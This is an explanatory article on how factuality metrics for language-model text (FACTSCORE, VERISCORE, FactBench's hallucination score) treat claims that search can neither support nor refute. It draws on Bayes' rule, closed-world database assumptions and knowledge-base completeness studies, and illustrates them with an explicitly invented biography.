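# Scoring generated claims for which no evidence can be found

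## How a generated claim is checked, and what it means to find nothing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently, but some of what they write is false. To measure how much, researchers usually use a program that splits a text into short statements, looks for evidence on each in Wikipedia, on the web or in another collection, decides what the evidence establishes, and turns those decisions into a score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) call this the decompose-retrieve-verify pipeline in *ElementCheck* and describe it as the usual basis for judging long generated texts.

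A search often fails to settle whether a claim is true. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) gave three people 320 claims from model-written answers, each with up to ten Google results, and asked whether the results supported or contradicted the claim. The annotators found support for 55 per cent, a contradiction for under 3 per cent, and neither for the remaining 42 per cent. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how to count the claims with neither.

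### A biography of someone few people have heard of

Generated biographies are the standard test case. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) chose them for *FACTSCORE* because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Accuracy dropped steeply for more obscure people. For example, ChatGPT's score fell from 80 per cent for the best known to 16 per cent for the least known.

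Take an invented engineer, Ilse Varga, and suppose that a model produces this account of her: "Ilse Varga grew up in Szeged and graduated from the engineering school in Budapest in 1915. She designed the footbridge at Makó, and in later life she taught evening classes for railway workers. Her bridges have a quiet dignity." A program, normally another language model, cuts the passage into claims, short statements that can stand on their own:

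- Ilse Varga grew up in Szeged.
- Ilse Varga graduated from the engineering school in Budapest in 1915.
- Ilse Varga designed the footbridge at Makó.
- Ilse Varga taught evening classes for railway workers.

Her name replaces "she" because the program checks each claim separately. The sentence about quiet dignity is left out because no document could show it to be true or false. Splitting text into claims can also cause problems. Wang and colleagues describe claims that lose necessary context or no longer match the meaning of the original sentence. Song and colleagues show an earlier checker splitting one remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on St Helena, into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The remark therefore counts four times in the score.

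The program then searches a body of text, called its knowledge source. Checkers differ in how they query it. Song and colleagues send the claim itself to Google and keep the titles and snippets of the results. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) check encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory. They search only for the name of the subject, so that an article's wording cannot influence the evidence used to test it.

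Suppose the search for Varga finds a local-history page that lists her at a Szeged school throughout her childhood, and a register of graduates that gives her year as 1921. A page on Makó's bridges describes the footbridge without naming a designer. The search finds nothing about evening classes. The verifier, which may be a model or a person, compares each claim with these findings and gives one of three verdicts. The Szeged claim is supported and the graduation claim is refuted. The footbridge and evening-class claims are unresolved because the evidence neither establishes nor contradicts them. This verdict is also called inconclusive, undecidable, insufficient or "not enough information".

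Evidence refutes a claim only if it states something incompatible with the claim. Saeed and Razniewski included this rule in their verifier's instructions, with worked examples. If a claim dates a school's founding to 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence only places the school in Paris and mentions its art programmes, the verdict is "insufficient". The verifier still sometimes marked claims as refuted when the evidence merely didn't mention them. A filter that searched its explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" reclassified 2.3 per cent of the refuted verdicts as insufficient.

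What remains is arithmetic, and it depends on the footbridge and the evening classes.

| What happens to the two unresolved claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| They count against the text (supported share) | 1 supported out of 4 checked | 25% |
| They drop out (precision among resolved claims) | 1 supported out of 2 resolved | 50% |
| They appear separately | 1 supported, 1 refuted, 2 unresolved | 25% / 25% / 50% |

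The supported share is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims the program checked, so each unresolved claim lowers it. Precision among resolved claims is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and refuted claims. The gap looks worse when stated as an error rate. The passage is three quarters wrong if every claim that isn't supported counts as an error, and one quarter wrong if only refuted claims do.

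Neither figure measures how much of the passage is true. If Varga did design the footbridge and did teach the classes, three of the four claims are true. If the model made both up, only one is. The verdicts would be the same in either case. A model could also fill a biography with untraceable detail and keep a high precision among resolved claims, because that precision leaves out claims for which no evidence was found. The supported share counts those claims against the model, so it lowers the score of an accurate biography of someone about whom little has been written. Published metrics differ in how they treat such claims.

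### Ways of finding nothing

A search may find nothing because nobody wrote the fact down. Evening classes a century ago could easily have left no trace that a search engine reaches, and a claim about them would then stay unresolved even if it were true. Even big encyclopedias have large gaps of this kind. Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 articles at random from about a million that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had written on subjects it suggested itself. Wikipedia had a page on 567 of the 1,000 subjects.

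A checker can also miss a record that exists. In an example from Min and colleagues, a generated biography said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Annotators marked the claim as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page leaves it out, but the newspaper's own page confirms it. Sometimes the evidence is not in the collection being searched. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, examined 99 real-world claims for which human fact-checkers had cited web pages. Each claim had its own archive of web documents to search. The archive held every cited page for 39 of the claims and none for 33, so no method of searching it could have found the missing pages.

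A claim can go unresolved even when search has found all the evidence, because the checker may fail to use it. In a test where search was deliberately easy, Pavlíček and colleagues counted 34 claims that their checker returned as "not enough information" although the correct answer was supported or refuted. The verifier had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these cases, the model itself did not reach a definite verdict. In the other 18 it did, but validation rules overturned the verdict, for example because the model had marked no passage as backing its answer. The test used one small model and tiny stores of hand-picked evidence, so it does not measure how often search fails in ordinary use.

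The footbridge claim has a different problem, because the evidence confirms the bridge but not who designed it. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, and often the evidence doesn't link the parts. One of their examples is the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. Sources can also disagree, though this was rare. Of the 320 claims, seven had some results that supported them and others that contradicted them.

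Vague wording can also make a claim hard to check. Another claim in that set was that a systematic review on nicotine and sex differences had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, but it didn't identify the review. The claim is factual, and a particular article would settle it, but a searcher cannot know which one.

Finally, the model may have made the claim up. Sources mostly record what happened, so a checker can refute a false claim only when it conflicts with something on record, as the wrong graduation year did. Nobody has had a reason to write that Ilse Varga did not teach railway workers. An invented claim that conflicts with no record therefore gets the same verdict as a true one that nobody wrote down.

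### A verdict on the claim and its evidence together

The single label cannot separate these cases because it does not describe the claim alone. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) treats "not enough information" as a property of the pair (*c*, *E*), where *c* is the claim and *E* is the set of evidence the verifier receives. The label may change when *E* changes, even if the claim and the world stay the same. For example, the footbridge claim could become supported or refuted if a library in Makó put its old newspapers online. Saeed and Razniewski, who ran their checks between January and March 2026, acknowledge that the labels on their own unresolved claims could change in this way. Min and colleagues had already built this idea into their definition. They ask whether a chosen knowledge source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in some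 global sense.

People have to check unresolved claims by hand to find out how many are true. For *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two annotators recheck 570 claims from four models that their program had found undecidable after searching the web. The annotators judged 57 per cent of them factual and 43 per cent not. The factual share was 68 per cent for GPT-4o and close to half for two models from Meta's Llama family. Treating all the unresolved claims in this sample as errors would have been badly wrong, and so would treating them all as true. There is no reason to expect the same split with another search engine, or on subjects as obscure as Ilse Varga.

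A checker can withhold acceptance from a claim without calling it false. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim, which stays unaccepted until evidence establishes it, much as a statistician keeps the null hypothesis until there is enough evidence to reject it. Its verdict "uncertain" requires relevant evidence that fails to resolve the claim. The footbridge fits this description, but the evening classes fit it less easily because the search found nothing on them. Saeed and Razniewski's rules put both under "insufficient". Two checkers can therefore agree on all the evidence and still report different numbers of unresolved claims.

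### Statements that no evidence could settle

"Her bridges have a quiet dignity" belongs in none of the three classes because it is an opinion, and opinions, metaphors and advice can't be checked. An unresolved claim does have an answer, but the search did not find it. Song and colleagues' program drops uncheckable material before searching, such as an answer's comparison of betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. How much it drops depends on the kind of text. It extracted about two checkable claims per sentence from generated biographies and three per hundred sentences from short stories.

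Under the instructions that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave their model, reprinted in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a claim must be specific and identify everything it refers to. A claim about "the war" fails if nothing indicates which war. Evaluative words are allowed if objective context fixes their meaning, so "more viable" can pass where economic or physical facts would decide the matter.

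Statements that this filter misses usually end up as unresolved claims and distort the score. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the larger of the two Llama models had a lower proportion of unsupported claims but the highest proportion of undecidable ones among the four models they compared. On their hardest prompts, its measured precision was slightly below the smaller model's, at 68.6 against 70.1 per cent. They read 30 of the cases where the gap was widest and found that the larger model often used adjectives. It called a handbook on the Debian operating system a "solid foundation" for understanding the basics, and the verifier, which had found one mixed opinion of the book, labelled the claim undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guidebook to Debian basics, and the verifier labelled that claim supported, so the difference in tone affected measured accuracy.

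### Why references are a special case

Generated texts often cite sources, and a citation is also a claim that the source exists. Suppose the biography of Varga ended with a reference to an article about her, with author, title, journal and year. If a search finds no such article, the verdict under the ordinary rules is again "unresolved", because no database contains a statement that the article does not exist.

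Yet this failed search is more informative than the failed search for evening classes. Publishing a work normally creates a record that libraries and bibliographic databases collect, while nobody keeps a general register of evening classes. The query is also more exact because it includes a title, an author and a year, although it can still miss a real article cited under a garbled title. An empty result for a recent paper in a large medical journal is therefore a strong sign that a model invented it. For a 1958 article in a Hungarian railway magazine, it is a much weaker sign, because the databases may never have listed the magazine.

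## When the silence of a source counts against a claim

Failing to find a journal article is stronger evidence against a claim than failing to find evening classes, even though both searches lead to the same verdict. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, can be used to calculate the difference. It needs three inputs: the probability that the claim is true before anyone searches, the probability that a check leaves a true claim unresolved, and the probability that it leaves a false claim unresolved.

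### The calculation

Let *p*, the prior, be the probability that the claim is true before the search. Let *T* stand for a true claim, *F* for a false one, and *S* (for silence) for a check that neither supports nor refutes the claim. A vertical bar means "given", so P(*S* | *T*) is the probability of silence given that the claim is true. After a silent check, the probability that the claim is true is

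P(*T* | *S*) = *p* P(*S* | *T*) / [*p* P(*S* | *T*) + (1 − *p*) P(*S* | *F*)]

The top of the fraction is the probability that the claim is true and the check is silent. The bottom is the total probability that the check is silent, whether the claim is true or false.

Silence counts against the claim if the whole fraction is smaller than *p*. Dividing both sides of that inequality by *p* and multiplying by the bottom of the fraction gives

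P(*S* | *T*) < *p* P(*S* | *T*) + (1 − *p*) P(*S* | *F*)

Subtracting *p* P(*S* | *T*) from both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* leaves P(*S* | *T*) < P(*S* | *F*). Silence therefore lowers the probability of a claim exactly when it is more likely for a false claim than for a true one. Silence that is equally likely for both does not change the probability, and silence that is more likely for a true claim raises it.

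Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, so *p* is 0.8. Suppose also that the checker never refutes a true claim or supports a false one. The table shows the results of checking these claims in a well-documented field and in an obscure one. The check's success rates are invented.

| | Well-documented field | Obscure field |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true claims that the check supports | 95% | 20% |
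| Share of false claims that the check refutes | 40% | 5% |
| True claims left unresolved | 40 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| False claims left unresolved | 120 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Probability that an unresolved claim is true | 40/160 = 0.25 | 640/830 = 0.77 |
| Supported share | 760/1,000 = 76% | 160/1,000 = 16% |
| Precision among resolved claims | 760/840 = 90% | 160/170 = 94% |

In the well-documented field, an unresolved claim is probably false, because the search would nearly always have confirmed a true one. In the obscure field, an unresolved claim is probably still true, and finding no evidence barely lowers its probability from 0.8. Counting every unresolved claim as an error would be right three times in four in the first field and wrong more than three times in four in the second.

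Both scores miss the real figure of 80 per cent. The supported share would be correct only if the check confirmed every true claim. Precision among resolved claims would be correct only if the check were as likely to support a true claim as to refute a false one. Leaving unresolved claims out of the denominator is therefore safe only when silence is uninformative, meaning that the check leaves equal shares of true and false claims unresolved. In both fields here, the check resolves a larger share of true claims than of false ones, so precision is too high.

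The formula does not depend on why the check was silent. A missing record, a poor query and a hesitant verifier all affect the result only through P(*S* | *T*) and P(*S* | *F*). If a verifier returned "not enough information" for nine claims in ten, whatever the evidence, these two probabilities would be close together and its silence would be almost worthless as evidence.

Searching another source helps only if its gaps differ from those of the sources already searched. In the obscure field, each independent search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Five such searches would lower the probability from 0.80 to 0.63. Five websites that copy from one another count as little more than one search.

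### Reading the gaps in a database

Database researchers also had to decide what a missing record means. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes two opposite assumptions. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the database does not record or imply is false. In Reiter's example, an airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the user concludes that it doesn't. Under the open-world assumption, an unrecorded statement may be true or false.

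The open-world assumption can give strange answers. Reiter imagines four teachers, three students and a table of who teaches whom. Two of the teachers appear beside student B. Under the open-world assumption, the question "Who does not teach B?" returns no names, because a missing entry doesn't establish that a teacher does not teach B. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter the eight pairs in which no teaching takes place as well as the four in which it does. In most databases, negative facts far outnumber positive ones.

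The closed-world assumption saves that labour, but Reiter pointed out that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". It can even contradict the database. If a town record states that either Ilse Varga or her business partner designed the footbridge at Makó, the record doesn't establish that Varga designed it, so the closed-world assumption makes that claim false. It makes the claim about her partner false for the same reason, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in databases whose statements never contain such alternatives, but ordinary prose often contains them.

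Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues proposed a rule between the two in *AMIE*. Their program looks for regularities in knowledge bases, which are large collections of machine-readable facts about people, places and things. For example, the husband of a child's mother is usually the child's father. To judge a regularity, they had to count its wrong predictions, but knowledge bases generally store only true statements. Treating every unrecorded prediction as wrong would have defeated their purpose of finding new facts. They instead made the partial completeness assumption, which is that if a knowledge base lists any value of a given kind for a subject, it lists all of them. A predicted father counts as wrong if the knowledge base names a different father, and is left out of the count if it names none.

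Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a deliberately incomplete entry for Marie Curie to explain these ideas. It gives her citizenship as Polish and mentions no pets. The three assumptions lead to these answers:

| Question | Closed world | Open world | Partial completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she a Polish citizen? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
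| Was she an Australian citizen? | No | Unknown | No |
| Was she a French citizen? | No | Unknown | No |
| Did she have a pet? | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Curie held French citizenship, so two of the three assumptions give the wrong answer to the third question. The open-world assumption avoids the mistake only because, as Razniewski and colleagues observe, it never produces the answer "no".

How often partial completeness holds depends on the kind of fact. In the AMIE paper, Galárraga and colleagues argued that it was reasonable even for facts with several values if the knowledge base came from a single source, because such a base usually contains all the values or none. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016) later tested this in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*. They sampled 200 subjects for each kind of fact in two large knowledge bases, YAGO and Wikidata. For kinds of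 fact that could have several values, they asked crowd workers to look for values missing from the knowledge base.

If YAGO listed at least one citizenship for a person, its list was complete in 97 per cent of cases. The figure was 84 per cent for spouses, 70 per cent for places of graduation and 36 per cent for children. In Wikidata the figure for children was only 15 per cent. YAGO's figure for children rose to 55 per cent when people with no child listed were included, probably because many of them really had no children. These estimates are rough, because YAGO listed very few children, and probably generous, because the workers saw only the first four web pages that a search engine returned. A list counted as complete if three workers found nothing to add, so the measure of completeness itself relied on failed searches.

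Completeness also matters when a source seems to contradict a claim. The register's date for Varga's graduation conflicts with the biography's only if she graduated from the school once. That is a safe assumption, and it is even safer to assume that a person has only one birthplace. If the biography had named a daughter and the local-history page mentioned only a son, a checker who called the claim false would be assuming that the page listed all her children. Saeed and Razniewski follow the open-world assumption, so their verifier must never treat silence as refutation. Such a verifier still has to decide which kinds of fact allow only one value.

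### Claims that something did not happen

Biographies also contain negative claims, for example that someone never married or never returned home. There are practically endless true statements of this kind about any person, and Razniewski and colleagues note that a knowledge base could store only the few that people find interesting. Stephen Hawking's failure to win the Nobel Prize in Physics is one of these, but nobody records the thousands of lesser prizes he didn't win.

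For negative claims, finding no evidence often makes the claim more likely to be true. An example is the claim that a well-known physicist never won a certain major prize. Suppose that a check supports 5 per cent of such claims when they are true, because sources rarely mention them, and refutes 95 per cent when they are false, because the list of winners exposes them. With the same prior of 0.8, the check leaves 760 of 800 true claims and 10 of 200 false ones unresolved, so an unresolved claim is true with a probability of 0.99. A checker that follows the usual rules would still report "not enough information", and the claim would count as a failure in the supported share.

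The effect of silence on a denial depends on how likely a source is to contradict the denial if it is false. Suppose the biography claimed that Varga never worked abroad. If a source would confirm such a claim 2 per cent of the time when it is true and contradict it 5 per cent of the time when it is false, silence would raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.800 to 0.805.

Razniewski and colleagues describe ways of marking the parts of a database where a missing entry is reliable evidence against a claim. One is to state that a list is complete. If the list of Marie Curie's doctoral students is complete and Louis de Broglie isn't on it, she did not supervise him. Another is to use a known total. If a reliable source gives the number of physics laureates as 218 and the database already has 218 names, any further name is wrong. But if the source gives Curie 37 awards and the database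 has two, the absence of a particular award is very weak evidence that she didn't receive it.

Prose can suggest that information is complete without saying so. A sentence about Curie taking her daughters Irène and Eve to school implies that she had no other daughters, because otherwise the writer would normally have written "two of her daughters". Researchers have trained programs to recognise such passages, but Razniewski and colleagues report only moderate accuracy. The programs scored between 45 and 75, depending on the kind of fact, on a scale where 100 is perfect and both missed passages and false alarms lower the score.

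### The dispute over absence of evidence

An essay on Read the Sequences, a website of writings on reasoning, argues against the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which seems to contradict the calculation. If an observation would make a hypothesis more probable, failing to make that observation always makes the hypothesis less probable, though perhaps by very little. This is because the probability before looking is a weighted average of the probability after making the observation and the probability after failing to make it. If the first is above the average, the second must be below it.

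A source's silence need not count against a claim, even if finding support would count in its favor. A fact-check can end in support, refutation or silence. If support makes a claim more probable, then failing to find support makes it less probable. But that failure includes both refutation and silence, and the refutations may account for the whole drop. For example, silence can make it more probable that a famous physicist never won a prize, even though a page saying so would also make it more probable.

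In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", with the fossil record as his central example. A fossil intermediate between two living species would support the hypothesis that they share an ancestor. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, failing to find one counts against that hypothesis, but very weakly, because a shared ancestor would seldom have left such a fossil. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used Bayes' rule to measure the strength of individual arguments from ignorance, which infer that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Textbooks traditionally list these arguments as a fallacy.

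A narrower version of the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is consistent with probability theory. In this version, an observation is scientific evidence only if the probabilities behind it have an objective basis. A checker who finds nothing, and has only a hunch that a true claim would have turned up, could then have a reason to doubt the claim but no scientific evidence against it. To have such evidence, the checker would need a measured rate at which true claims of that kind turn up.

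*When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (Brewer) objects to the common rule of thumb that absence counts when finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even though they seldom expect to find any. Brewer argues that this is warranted because it gives them a framework for investigating the other assumptions involved. On this view, an empty search for Varga's evening classes would be a reason to ask whether any archive in the region kept records of adult education. Bayes' rule requires only that evidence be likelier if the hypothesis is true, so Brewer's cases are compatible with it. They show that weak evidence from absence may be most useful as a guide to where to look next.

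### Whether an unsupported claim is a fault anyway

All of this assumes that an unresolved claim matters only because it may be false. On the burden-of-proof view, by contrast, whoever asserts something must give the reader grounds for it, and an assertion without grounds is a fault whether or not it is true. The sentence about evening classes would then be a fault in the biography even if Varga had taught them for thirty years.

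There is a good argument for counting a source's silence against a claim when a language model generated the claim. A model that guesses at plausible details will sometimes be right, and a score that credits the correct guesses rewards guessing. Readers can't tell which guesses are correct, so they don't benefit from them.

The view also requires whoever makes a claim to justify it. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web, addresses a problem that earlier researchers had found, which is that some claims can be refuted only by someone who knows why the claimant made them. To refute "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks", for example, a checker needs to know that the claim rests on the idea that making the vaccines requires a chemical from sharks. AVERITEC names the original claimant for each claim so that people can trace the reasoning,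 which they cannot do for a bare sentence in a generated biography.

This view is hard to turn into a score. It concerns whether the writer had grounds for a claim, while the supported share measures whether the checker found any, which depends on the evidence searched. In the obscure field of the earlier table, scoring by the supported share would count 840 of the 1,000 claims as faults, although only 200 were false.

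Checking whether the text cites a source that backs the claim would be more faithful to the burden-of-proof view. But a text without citations would fail that test on every sentence, including the ones no reader would question, so the test also needs an exemption for common knowledge and someone to decide what that includes. The burden-of-proof view is a sound reason to report those 840 claims as unsupported, but not as false, and a figure labelled "error rate" or "hallucination rate" can lead readers to think they are false.

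### The numbers that the formula needs

A tally of verdicts is not enough to determine the inputs to Bayes' rule. A checker observes only the share of claims it supports and the share it refutes. These depend on three unknowns (how many claims are true, how often the check confirms a true one, and how often it refutes a false one), so many combinations of the three fit the same tally.

Song and colleagues' annotators found support for about 55 of every 100 claims and left 42 unresolved. Their verdicts are equally consistent with 60 of the 100 claims being true, which would make 5 of the unresolved claims true, and with 95 being true, which would make 40 of them true.

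Counting a source's silence against a claim therefore requires measuring its coverage, the share of true claims of a given kind that it records. Coverage limits how often a check can confirm a true claim, and it can be very low. Galárraga and colleagues reported that in 2016 Wikidata recorded the father of only 2 per cent of the people in it. DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, had 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, an award in computer science. Coverage also varied widely within a single source, which one overall figure would hide. YAGO was complete on the place of death for 43 per cent of people overall and for 97 per cent of those about whom it held the most facts, but its citizenship records were complete for only about 2 per cent of people in both groups.

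Razniewski and colleagues describe a method from ecology for estimating how much a source leaves out. A biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If 40 per cent of the next day's catch carries a mark, the seven were probably about 40 per cent of the population, which makes about 17 fish. For a knowledge base that volunteers edit, researchers treat each edit as a catch. If most of the items in a sample of edits turn up only once, many more are probably still missing. On Wikidata, these estimates approached the correct total for five of the eight categories tested.

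This works for categories with clear boundaries, such as member states of the United Nations. Razniewski and colleagues point out that many kinds of fact lack them. Albert Einstein played the violin, but nobody could say whether a complete list of his hobbies should include going for walks. Many claims in a generated biography are of this kind, so coverage of them can't be measured against a total.

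The rate at which checks refute false claims is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the kinds of errors the model makes. Checks leave a larger share of false claims unresolved when a model invents evening classes than when it misremembers dates. With the same source and the same search, silence would therefore be stronger evidence against the claims of the model that invents classes.

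## Published scoring rules and what each does with an unresolved claim

Published metrics do not estimate these rates. Each applies a fixed rule to unresolved claims, and every such rule implies a guess about how many of them are false. Suppose a checker supports *s* claims, refutes *r* and leaves *u* unresolved, and let *n* be the total. Suppose also that its definite verdicts are all correct. If a share *q* of the unresolved claims is false, then

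error rate = (*r* + *q* × *u*) / *n*

Every number here except *q* comes from a tally of verdicts. The value of *q* is 1 if all unresolved claims count as errors and 0 if only refuted claims do.

The 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people check make a convenient test because the annotators recorded three separate verdicts, with 176 claims supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. OpenAI's GPT-4 had extracted the claims from answers to several kinds of prompt, including requests for biographies and questions about history. Three annotators judged the same 50 claims, and each judged another 90 alone. All three agreed on 41 of the shared 50, and 15 of those 41 were inconclusive. Annotators therefore often agreed that a claim was inconclusive, although claims on which no two annotators agreed were also recorded that way.

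### Counting unresolved claims as failures

FACTSCORE, the metric of Min and colleagues, is the supported share. For a generated answer *y*,

*f*(*y*) = (claims in *y* that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims in *y*)

A model's FACTSCORE is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts that it answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. It does not assume that the source is complete, but the source must be complete if the score is to measure accuracy rather than the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues treat the score as accuracy when they call commercial models "riddled with errors".

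They also looked at what the label "not supported" contained. They sorted 30 such claims, all from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers:

| Why the claim was labelled "not supported" | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A single Wikipedia sentence contradicts it | 13 | 43.3% |
| The page omits something it should have mentioned | 7 | 23.3% |
| The claim is subjective | 5 | 16.7% |
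| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | 10.0% |
| The claim is irrelevant to the person | 1 | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% |

Fewer than half of these claims conflicted with a sentence in the source. For the seven in the second row, the annotators read the whole page, found no mention of the claim, and treated that as a contradiction. One claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. Film pages usually list the cast, so this omission is good evidence against the claim. The evidence against the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities is weaker. His page doesn't mention it, but many pages about actors would leave this out even if it were true. Both claims count equally as errors. The annotators' mistakes also tended to come from omissions, as in the case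 of Zamfir Arbore's newspaper. Thirty claims from one system are too few to establish how common any of these cases is. A model that writes from memory would probably produce a different mix, since PerplexityAI often copied its text from search results.

Two other decisions about the denominator moved the scores by several points. Annotators did not check claims they marked as irrelevant. The published percentages for PerplexityAI are 64.9 supported, 11.1 not supported, 14.8 irrelevant and 9.3 unanswered. They reproduce its FACTSCORE of 71.5 only if the irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. Without them, the score would be about 85. FACTSCORE does exclude unanswered prompts. ChatGPT declined 14.2 per cent of the requests, and its score of 58.3 covers only the biographies it wrote. Counting each refusal as zero would lower the score to 50.0. Because a model can raise its FACTSCORE by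 refusing or by writing less, Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims beside it.

In the automatic version of FACTSCORE, the verifier receives a claim with retrieved passages and must answer "true" or "false", so it has to count every unresolved claim as either supported or unsupported. When ChatGPT was the verifier, most of its mistakes were marking unsupported claims as supported. A smaller verifier built on Meta's LLaMA gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 75.4, while human annotators gave them 58.3. Min and colleagues then added a separate test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how predictable it is from the source. When a claim had to pass both this test and the LLaMA verifier, the score was 58.7. ChatGPT was still better at judging individual claims, but the combined method's average was closer to the human score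 because its mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

VERISCORE, the metric of Song and colleagues, deals with uncheckable statements before the search begins. SAFE, which it was meant to improve on, splits an answer into claims, rewrites them to remove vague references and then uses a relevance check to decide which are worth checking. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's lists of claims contained remarks such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", and that its relevance check discarded some claims that could have been checked. Three people compared the two methods' lists for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, so it is good evidence about the two ways of extracting claims but weaker evidence about the complete programs.

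After extracting a claim, VERISCORE treats it much as FACTSCORE does. The verifier requires support for every part of a claim, and labels the claim "contradicted" if any part is contradicted. Song and colleagues then merge "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one class, "unsupported", because their annotators found so few contradictions. A separate class for contradictions would therefore be nearly empty, but this doesn't show that the inconclusive claims, which make up 135 of the 144 claims in the merged class, are false.

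The size of claims also affects the share left unresolved. Song and colleagues treat the statement that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California as one claim with three parts. If a search confirmed the founder and the year but not the state, VERISCORE would record one unsupported claim out of one. A program that split the statement into three claims would record two supported claims out of three.

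The merged class is still in use. Wang and colleagues combine refuted claims with those that lack evidence in their main comparison of checkers, and report the three-label result separately. On 2,468 sentences that all the compared checkers had judged, their program had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each label) of 0.738 with two labels, and VERISCORE had 0.744. With three labels, the scores were 0.571 and 0.518 respectively. Any checker scores lower when there are more labels to choose from, so the drop itself means little. But the two-label scores don't show the difference in how well the two programs separate false claims from unresolved ones.

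### Rewarding answers for length

Precision alone favours short, cautious answers. Song and colleagues therefore adopted a combined measure from SAFE, F1@K. Precision *P* is the supported share, *s*/*n*. Recall *R* is *s*/*K*, with a maximum of 1, where *K* is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. They set *K* to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced on the same kind of task. The score for one answer is

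F1@K = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

and it is 0 if no claim has support. A model's VERISCORE for a domain is the average over its answers. (The printed definition of *s* includes a division by *n*, but the text calls it the number of supported claims, and dividing twice would make no sense.)

As long as an answer has no more than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies. Substituting *s*/*n* and *s*/*K* gives

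F1@K = 2*s* / (*n* + *K*)

An unresolved claim adds 1 to *n*, but the *K* in the denominator reduces the penalty. With *K* = 20, a short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 18/30, or 0.60. A longer answer with 18 supported claims out of 30 scores 36/50, or 0.72, although its precision is lower (0.60 against 0.90).

Under the simplified formula, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than *s*/(*n* + *K*), which is half the current score. The longer answer therefore gains from any extra claim with more than a 36 per cent chance of support, including many that will probably go unresolved. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, recall cannot rise, and an extra claim improves precision on average only if its chance of support is higher than the answer's current precision.

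### Giving unresolved claims a partial weight

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues charge an answer for its unresolved claims, but less than for its refuted ones. Their hallucination score for an answer *R* is

H(*R*) = (|US| + α|UD|) / √|V|

Here |US| is the number of unsupported claims, excluding undecidable ones, |UD| is the number of undecidable claims, and |V| is the number of all checkable claims. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues set it to 0.5. They give undecidable claims a reduced weight because such a claim may be accurate but lack context or rest on outdated training data, a web search may be unable to confirm it, or it may combine real facts in a plausible way that nobody can check.

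The weight has the same function as *q*. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues rechecked 570 undecidable claims, found that 43 per cent were not factual, and rounded that share to a half to set the weight. A half is about right for the two Llama models but too harsh for GPT-4o, because fewer of its undecidable claims were not factual.

The square root makes the score sensitive to length. An answer with 25 claims, of which 5 are undecidable and the rest supported, scores 2.5/5 = 0.5. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores 10/10 = 1. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted this effect so that many correct claims in a long answer would not mask its errors. This suits their purpose of finding prompts that draw bad answers from models, but H is not an error rate and can exceed 1. Treating Song and colleagues' 320 claims as one answer would give 76.5/17.9, or about 4.3, whereas dividing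 the same numerator by 320 gives 23.9 per cent.

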